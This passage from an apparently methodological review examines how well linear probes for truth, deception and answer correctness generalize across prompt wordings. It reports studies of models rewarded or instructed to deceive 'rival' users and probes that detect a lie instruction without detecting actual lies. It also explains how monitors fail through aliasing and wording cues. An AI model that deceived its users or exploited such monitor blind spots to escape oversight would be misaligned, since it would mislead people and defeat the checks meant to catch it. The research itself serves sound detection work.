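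Training volume also grows with k, since a model that sees each example in three templates takes three times as many training steps as a model that sees it in one. Sadrieh argues that longer training on a single template would only repeat the same examples, and reports that early tests showed no gain from it. Training volume is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise in accuracy, although a run with a fixed total number of steps would have settled the question.

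A probe's curve may not have the same shape. Extra templates help a difference-of-means probe by averaging out the template-specific parts of the activations, without changing the activations themselves. Fine-tuning can change the activations and might make those parts smaller. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning the whole model to judge truth did worse than a probe with one training task, but reached 77.7% with all 14, about seven points more than the better probe.

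### Mixing ten templates when the model gives wrong answers

More templates can also make a probe worse. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. In the addition task, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum if it equals the true sum with the first digit raised by one. They trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with "Bob", to see whether the probes could still find the right answer in the activations when the model's output was wrong.

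Their score is the share of a performance gap that the probe recovers:

recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe that has learned Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts. A probe scores 0 if it only matches the floor and 1 if it matches the ceiling.

They compared three set-ups on Mistral 7B. The first writes all the questions of a dataset in one template. The second picks a template at random for each question from ten or more that differ in style and syntax. The third also varies the text but puts it inside a fixed outer template that ends with "Is the statement factually correct?" Some of their methods use contrast pairs, running each question twice, once with each possible answer attached, and reading the activations at the answer.

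| Method | One template | Mixture | Mixture in a fixed outer template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Difference of means | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Logistic regression, contrast pairs | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Difference of means, contrast pairs | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Consistency search, no labels | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.52 |
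| Top component, no labels | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Average in the paper | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.61 |

The average includes two further versions of the unsupervised methods, trained on all the questions rather than only Alice's easy ones. Mallen and colleagues conclude from this average that mixing templates makes knowledge harder to extract linearly, and that the fixed outer template mitigates this. That conclusion is too broad for probes trained with labels. Without the four unsupervised rows, the averages are 0.76, 0.74 and 0.65, so the mixture barely lowers the score, while the outer template makes it worse. For plain logistic regression, the scores correspond to an AUROC of about 0.81 with one template and 0.82 with the mixture.

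The toy model suggests why the methods without labels lose accuracy. A difference of means uses the labels to sort the activations into two groups, each with the same mixture of templates, so much of the variation between templates cancels. The "top component" method, which has no labels, takes the difference between the two activations in each contrast pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. With ten templates, that direction may reflect which template a question came in. A fixed ending would make the activations at the answer more alike across templates and leave truth as the main source of variation. Mallen and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the recovery in accuracy of both unsupervised methods in the third column.

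Their comparison has only two template counts, one and at least ten, and the test questions use the same mixture of templates as the training questions. It therefore corresponds to the right-hand column of the toy model's first table, where more templates never help. Logistic regression nevertheless rose from 0.63 with one template to 0.70 with at least ten. The probe also had to generalize from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones, and varied wording may have kept it from relying on features that do not carry over.

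## What passing or failing on unseen wording shows

Suppose a truth probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on new items in templates it never saw. The natural conclusion is that it reads truth and that the wording hardly matters. This conclusion depends on three premises:

1. No information about the test items or test templates reached the probe during training.
2. The test templates represent the wordings that the claim covers.
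3. No variable other than truth goes with the label in every template.

If all three premises are true, the probe must be using something that correlates with the label in the new wordings, and truth is the only candidate. The argument is valid, so an objection has to target one of the premises. The last is the hardest to defend, because rewording an item leaves many other variables unchanged.

### Text that the model already knows

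A crossed split, with the layer and cutoff chosen on training data alone, prevents the usual leaks, but it controls only what the probe was trained on. The language model may have been trained on the test sentences or very similar ones, so a template that is new to the probe can be familiar to the model. This matters because Haller and colleagues found that true and false statements become harder to separate as the text becomes less familiar to the model.

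A researcher may only need a probe that works on ordinary English, but success there is weak evidence that it will work on misspelled, slangy or translated text.

### A test template without the usual cue

Test templates are unrepresentative if they all share a cue with the training templates. Dylan Jayabahu gives an example in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. Jayabahu trained probes on Gemma-2-9B to detect whether a prompt contained an honest or a deceptive instruction, and wrote the pair of instructions in five wordings. Four of them used opposing words, such as "truth" and "falsehood" or "disclose" and "withhold". The fifth avoided such words and only specified which value to report. Each probe trained on four wordings and faced the remaining one on new trials:

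| Held-out wording | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 | Layer 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest AUROC among the four with opposing words | 0.969 | 0.825 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.942 |
| The one without them | 0.404 | 0.501 | 0.991 | 0.974 | 0.867 |

Without the fifth wording, the layer-8 probe would probably have looked excellent. Jayabahu suspected that it relied on the opposing words, and tested this by training probes on one wording at a time. At layer 8, probes trained on one of the other four wordings had a mean AUROC of 0.948 on the remaining three and 0.497 on the fifth. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B also did worst on the wording without opposing words.

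A researcher can guess which cue a probe might use and write a test template without it. The score on that template should be reported separately because an average can hide a failure there. At layer 8, for example, the mean over all five wordings is 0.87, which looks respectable. The probe did pass this harder test at layers 24 and 32.

### A truth probe that reads the model's answer

A probe could be trained on yes-or-no questions such as "Is Paris in France?", with the correct answer as the label. It would read the last token of the prompt, just before the model replies. Suppose it actually detects the answer the model is about to give.

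As long as the model answers truthfully, its answer and the correct answer are the same on every question. Rewording "Is Paris in France?" as "Does France contain Paris?" changes neither, so a probe that tracks the model's answer instead of the correct one still passes on held-out templates and gives all paraphrases the same verdict. Extra training templates don't help, because they all contain the same confound. A format transplant doesn't help either if the model still answers truthfully. But if the model starts to lie, the probe will label every lie as true.

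One could object that real models make mistakes, so the two labels never coincide perfectly. Those mistakes are indeed the most useful items. Suppose the model answers 960 of 1,000 questions correctly:

| Questions | Probe that reads truth, with 4% errors | Probe that reads the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 96% | 96% |
| The 960 that the model gets right | 96% | 100% |
| The 40 that the model gets wrong | 96% | 0% |

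The overall accuracy is the same, and only the 40 wrong answers distinguish the probes. But the model may get those questions wrong because it hasn't learned the answer, and then even a good truth probe has nothing to detect. A clean test needs cases where the model has the right answer available but gives a different one.

### A game with allies and rivals

Jayabahu built such cases with prompts that each state a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for it. Under the rules, the model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The prompt also assigns a random letter to each value, so the output letter alone doesn't reveal the answer.

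On ally trials, the secret bit and the answer that the rules prescribe are always equal. Training a truth probe on these trials is therefore the same computation as training a probe for the prescribed answer, and it yields the same weights. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between two possible labels "perfect aliasing". On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth

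Jayabahu scored probes on rival trials that they had not trained on. One kind had trained on ally trials only and the other on both kinds, always with the secret bit as the label. The table gives their AUROC for truth at the final layer:

| Model | Rival trials answered falsely | Trained on allies only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
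| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive rivals | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

A linear probe can still recover the bit perfectly (last column), so the model has not stopped representing the truth. The 0.006 alone would not rule that out, and it might also suggest that the model had learned to hide the truth. The Mistral model had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, yet its ally-trained probe worked well on rival trials. Perfect aliasing therefore doesn't force a probe to follow the prescribed answer, but the training data cannot rule out that it will.

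Jayabahu recommends training truth probes on both kinds of context, so that the two labels differ in the training data. The evidence for this is incomplete, because the probes trained on both contexts had about 700 training trials, compared with 350 for those trained on one, and no comparison used equal numbers. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of it.

The remedy is also hard to apply because it needs labelled examples of deception, and nobody has these for a model they haven't yet caught deceiving. Researchers can get some by instructing a model to deceive, but Jayabahu cites an experiment in which probes trained on instructed deception worked on one model that deceived without instruction and failed on another.

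### A bit that the model must work out

To test whether the probe was reading a copy, Jayabahu changed the game so that the model had to infer the bit. A prompt might say that queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on both contexts read a stated bit by layer 4. It read an inferred bit at chance through layer 16 and perfectly from layer 24. This delay is evidence that the probe wasn't simply reading a number from the prompt.

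Jayabahu also tested this version on held-out templates, writing the problem in four templates with different subjects, variable names and comparison phrases, training the probe on two, and applying it unchanged to the other two. At layer 28 the AUROC was 0.984 on the held-out templates, against 1.000 on new trials in the training templates. The drop was 0.038 to 0.069 in later layers, but 0.285 at layer 20 and 0.221 at layer 24. A researcher who tested only layer 20 would have concluded that the probe depended heavily on its templates.

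Half the prompts stated the rule with "more than" and half with "fewer than", so the probe couldn't get the bit just by checking whether the first number was larger. When Jayabahu trained a probe only on "more than" prompts, it looked perfect on new prompts of that kind from layer 8 onward. On "fewer than" prompts, its AUROC was exactly 0 at layers 16 and 20. New templates that all said "more than" would not have exposed this shortcut, however much the rest of the text varied.

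The evidence comes from one model, which deceived rivals on only 54.5% of trials and told allies the correct bit on 73.3%. All four templates also require the same kind of comparison, so the test doesn't show that the probe would work for other inferences.

### Detecting an instruction to lie without detecting lies

Passing on unseen wording can mean little, and the probes for honest and deceptive instructions are the most direct example. At layers 24 and 32, they detected the instruction in wordings not used in training. Jayabahu then checked whether they also detected lies, since a developer might want to use them for that.

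The check uses the rival trials in which the prompt told the model to lie. The model sometimes disobeyed and told the truth, and a lie detector should score the obedient trials higher. Only two of the five wordings produced at least 25 trials of each kind:

| Held-out wording | Layer | AUROC for the instruction | AUROC for actual lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| With opposing words | 24 | 1.000 | 0.781 |
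| With opposing words | 32 | 0.998 | 0.652 |
| Without opposing words | 24 | 0.991 | 0.394 |
| Without opposing words | 32 | 0.974 | 0.200 |

The near-perfect scores in the third column are a success on unseen wording. But in the second wording, the probe tended to score true answers as more deceptive than lies. The results show that a probe can detect a deceptive instruction in any of these wordings without tracking whether the model obeys it. They don't show why the direction reversed, because the two rows for each layer come from probes trained on different wordings.

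Researchers can find out how closely two labels coincide without training a probe. If half the trials contain each instruction, the share on which "told to lie" and "lied" agree is

agreement = ½ [(1 − share of lies under the honest instruction) + share of lies under the deceptive one]

In one run with the five wordings, the model lied on 12.1% of rival trials under the honest instruction and 85.0% under the deceptive one, which gives an agreement of 0.865 between the instruction and the model's behavior. Only the other 13.5% of trials can separate the two interpretations. To expect at least 25 of them, a researcher needs 25 / (1 − agreement) trials. That is 185 here, 500 at an agreement of 0.95, and 2,500 at 0.99, and no number is enough if the labels always agree.

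### Correct answers that the model rejects

Aliasing also occurs without deception. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) studied probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. The model usually judges its correct answers to be correct, so such a probe could be detecting either correctness or the model's judgement.

Lu sampled eight answers to each question from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on maths problems and questions about film actors. For each question that had at least one right and one wrong answer, Lu picked one of each and asked the model whether it believed the answer. Keeping only confident judgements gives four groups:

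| | Model accepts its answer | Model rejects its answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | Both labels positive | Conflict |
| **Wrong answer** | Conflict | Both labels negative |

In the conflict cases, the model rejects correct answers and accepts wrong ones. A correctness probe should score the correct answers higher, while a probe of self-judgement should score the wrong ones higher. Lu trained a difference-of-means probe on one subject, using only correctness labels, and applied it to the other. In all eight comparisons (four models, two directions of transfer), the probe's scores matched the model's judgement instead of the truth.

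Lu then separated the two influences by computing two directions. The acceptance direction was the average effect of the model accepting an answer, computed separately among correct and wrong answers. The correctness direction was the average effect of an answer being correct, computed separately among accepted and rejected answers. The acceptance direction transferred between subjects in every model, but the correctness direction scored below chance on the conflict cases in every transfer. Differences in answer length or likelihood did not explain the pattern.

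A defender of correctness probes could reply that a probe can only read what the model represents. If a model believes a wrong answer, its activations may contain no trace of the right one. Lu's selection makes this more plausible because it keeps only questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. But then the result is more accurately called a probe of the model's belief. A developer who wants to catch confident mistakes needs a probe that works when the model's belief is wrong.

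The study shows that a confound can survive transfer from maths to film trivia, a much larger change than a new template, but it doesn't show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use.

### Text-only baselines

Training a classifier on the text alone, using the same templates as the probe, partly addresses confounds. If a simple word-count classifier also does well on the held-out templates, the texts contain a cue that the probe could be using.

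This check is especially useful for simple facts. Word counts don't indicate whether "The city of Dortmund is in Germany" is true, so a classifier that uses only word counts should score near 50% on new cities. A score of 70% would suggest a cue in the wording, such as obscure countries appearing more often in the false claims.

For other properties, the text itself determines the label, so the researcher has to compare the probe with the baseline. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this for probes that predict what a user's request would require of a model with tools. Each request has three yes-or-no labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world, such as by booking a flight. The researchers trained one probe for each label on 1,600 requests, and trained text classifiers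 on the same requests using word counts, short sequences of words and characters, and sentence embeddings.

The main test set has 920 requests, some from new subjects and benchmarks. A second has 220 requests with misleading wording. For example, one asks how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" lists, but the request gives the number, so the model doesn't need to look anything up. The table shows how often each classifier got all three labels right, with the probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Random guessing would get all three right 12.5% of the time.

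| Classifier | Main test | Misleading wording |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | 94.02% | 60.45% |
| Word counts | 83.26% | 38.64% |
| Words and character sequences | 85.98% | 35.91% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.13% | 37.27% |

On the main test, simple text classifiers came within 8 to 11 points of the probes, so a 94% score alone is weak evidence that the probes found anything deeper than wording. On the misleading requests, the gap grew to about 22 points. Probes on three other models also led the best text classifier by 20 to 24 points. These gaps are good evidence that the probes use information beyond the cues available to the text classifiers. But the probes' own scores fell by 34 points, so they also relied partly on misleading cues.

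A probe's lead over a text baseline also depends on how strong the baseline is. A larger language model trained on the same text might close much of the gap. But even a strong text classifier cannot reveal that a probe is reading the model's upcoming answer, because the classifier has no access to the activations. A probe with that flaw could easily outperform every text baseline, since the model's answers contain knowledge that simple text classifiers lack. Text baselines therefore help detect reliance on wording, but detecting reliance on the model's answer requires cases where that answer and the intended label disagree.

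### Three causes of failure

When a probe fails on new wording, the cutoff may be in the wrong place, the probe may point in the wrong direction, or the activations may contain less information about the property. The earlier model, in which true and false texts form two round clouds of activations, separates these causes. Let the clouds have a spread of 1 in every direction. The new wording moves both clouds together by a vector m, and the difference between their centres is now δ. For a frozen probe whose direction w has length 1,

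shift of every score = w · m

sensitivity of the frozen probe = w · δ = (length of δ) × cos θ

sensitivity of a refitted probe = length of δ

Here θ is the angle between w and δ, and the AUROC is Φ(sensitivity/√2), as before. Let δ have length 4 in the old wording, with w pointing straight along it and the cutoff halfway between the clouds. The three causes then give these results:

| Cause | What the new wording changes | Frozen AUROC | Frozen accuracy | Refitted AUROC |
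|---|---|---|---|---|
| (old wording) | Nothing | 0.998 | 98% | 0.998 |
| Shifted threshold | All scores rise by 3 | 0.998 | 58% | 0.998 |
| Changed direction | cos θ falls to 0.25 | 0.76 | 69% | 0.998 |
| Lost signal | Length of δ falls to 1 | 0.76 | 69% | 0.76 |

Results from the frozen probe alone cannot show whether the direction changed or the signal was lost. The causes can also occur together, as they may have for Mishra and colleagues, whose probe lost some AUROC on clinical notes and needed a very different cutoff.

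It makes sense to start with the cheapest checks:

1. Score the same items in their old wording, the step missing from Zolfaghari's paraphrase experiment, and check by hand that a sample of the rewordings keep their meaning.
2. Compute the frozen probe's AUROC within the new wording. If it has held up, reset the cutoff using some labelled texts in that wording.
3. If the AUROC has fallen, train a new probe on the new wording and test it on new items. If this works, the direction has changed. Then train one probe on both wordings together, since a single direction may serve both.
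4. If the refitted probe fails too, try other layers and token positions, more training texts and a non-linear probe. If these also fail, the signal is probably lost.

A successful refit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the new probe may have found a cue that exists only in the new wording. The new probe therefore needs the same controls as the original, including a text-only baseline.

### When frozen and refitted probes disagree

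A refitted probe can also fail where a frozen one succeeds. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 different instructions to deceive rivals, ranging from a hint to a strict command. Jayabahu fitted one ally-trained probe under a reference instruction and kept it frozen for the other 14, and for comparison trained a new ally-trained probe under each of those 14.

On rival trials, the refitted probes had AUROCs for truth between 0.080 and 1.000, while the frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Under one instruction, both probes classified every ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. The refitted probe scored low because it had learned a direction that pointed the wrong way, not because the instruction had destroyed or reversed the model's representation of the truth. This could happen because the ally trials can't separate truth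 from the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu took probes trained on both contexts with a stated bit and applied them unchanged to the inferred bit in a reward-trained Gemma-2-9B. They scored as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24. A changed direction would produce this pattern.

When refitting fails, we can conclude that the signal is lost only if the refitting data separate the property from competing properties, which is a reason to report frozen and refitted scores together. Jayabahu's frozen probe came from a single reference instruction, and a different one might have given a wider range.

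### Refitting on altered text

Haller and colleagues designed their whole study around refitted probes. They altered statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, translating them, negating them, or giving them the word order of Yoda, a *Star Wars* character, as in "Much to learn, you still have". They tested ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families on four datasets, using a linear probe, a small neural network, and a third method that asked the model directly whether each statement was correct.

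Each alteration had its own probes, trained and tested on it, so a lower AUROC reflects the activations rather than a probe fitted to an old template, at least for that layer and kind of probe.

The researchers plotted the AUROC for each version of a dataset against its average perplexity and fitted a straight line. A steeper negative slope means that the AUROC falls faster as the text becomes more surprising to the model. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on True-False, a set of simple statements about cities, animals and the like, the two probes had slopes of −0.43 and −0.46, and asking the model gave −0.64. The neural network's slopes on all four datasets differ greatly between models:

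| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.29 |

Haller and colleagues conclude that truth representations degrade in all the models. That holds for the Llama and OLMo models, but the slopes for the smaller Gemma model are close to zero, and the one on MMLU is positive. Its representations may be robust, or its probes may have started with an AUROC so low that it had little room to fall. The researchers left the smallest Llama model out of their comparison of model sizes for the latter reason, since its AUROC was 0.59 on the original statements.

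The sizes of the slopes are also hard to interpret. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but with one predictor, a slope standardised on both variables equals the correlation, which can't go below −1. Values such as −1.76 and −5.30 must be on another scale. The slope also depends on which questions are used. The −1.76 comes from 11 MMLU subjects, including three history subjects with passages more than ten times as long as the anatomy questions. The slopes for those three, from −1.80 to −2.04, are among the steepest of all 57 subjects. A separate MMLU comparison with the same model and probe gives −0.53. The table is reasonable evidence that AUROC falls as text becomes stranger, but poor evidence of how fast it falls.

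Translation lowered the AUROC without raising the text's perplexity, so perplexity doesn't explain the effect of every alteration. Negation changed neither the perplexity nor the probes' AUROC, which Haller and colleagues take as a sign that the representation is robust to it. They suggest that when earlier probes failed on negated statements, the trained probes were at fault. This fits the results of Poulis and colleagues, whose early-layer probes ranked negated statements almost perfectly backwards, which requires the representation to contain information that separates true from false statements.

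But the refitting test is very lenient for negation. If every statement contains a "not", a new probe can detect whether Paris is in Spain and output the opposite label, without using the "not". It would then do as well as before even if the model had never combined the "not" with the fact. A stricter test would mix negated and plain statements in the training data.

The researchers chose the best layer on the original statements and kept it for the altered ones, so a signal that had moved to another layer would look partly lost. But most models also did worse on altered text when asked directly, a method that doesn't depend on a choice of layer. The decline was at least as steep on MMLU questions that the model answered correctly in the usual benchmark format (−0.67, against −0.53 for all questions). A model can therefore answer a question correctly in the standard wording and still represent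 the answer's truth less clearly in an unusual one.

### When rewording changes the model's own answer

Rewording can change what the model does, so a changed verdict isn't always the probe's error. *Same Question, Different Answers* reports that some models could get an additional 30% of questions right if they only had to answer one of several phrasings correctly. Lucky guesses account for part of this, since more phrasings give a model more chances. A probe whose score changes along with the model's answer may be tracking the model accurately.

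Whether a change in a probe's output under paraphrase counts as a failure depends on the property. Paraphrasing "Paris is in France" can't change whether it is true. But rewording a prompt can change whether the model is about to comply with a request or has been swayed by a user's opinion, because these properties belong to a particular run of the model. The original label may then be wrong for the paraphrase.

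Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, separated out items of this kind. They gave four models anecdotes from an online forum and asked whether the writer was in the wrong, with a hint in favour of one answer. A monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. Their monitors are small sets of extra weights, rather than linear probes. These weights switch on after the conversation and answer a yes-or-no question about it.

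The researchers had another model paraphrase each anecdote and kept those for which the answer agreed with the hint in both wordings. They then picked out the items where rewording changed the model's answer without the hint, and therefore changed the correct label for the monitor. All the predictors did worse on these items. The largest drop in AUROC, 0.275, was for a simple baseline that uses only how strongly the model preferred its answer to the alternative. The trained monitors with access to the original run had the highest mean AUROC on these items in all four models.

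All the predictors received the items in their original wording, so rewording cannot have caused the drop. The paraphrases were used only to identify which items were hard. These are probably items on which the model was close to a tie, so a slight change in wording could change its choice. A baseline that relies on the strength of the model's preference would therefore do poorly on them.

A researcher can refine the paraphrase tests by recording the model's own answer under every wording and computing the probe's flip rate separately for items where that answer stays the same and items where it changes. Flips in the first group are much more likely to be probe errors. In the second group, a truth probe that flips together with the model may be detecting the model's answer instead of truth. Ordinary paraphrase tests miss this confound when the model answers consistently.
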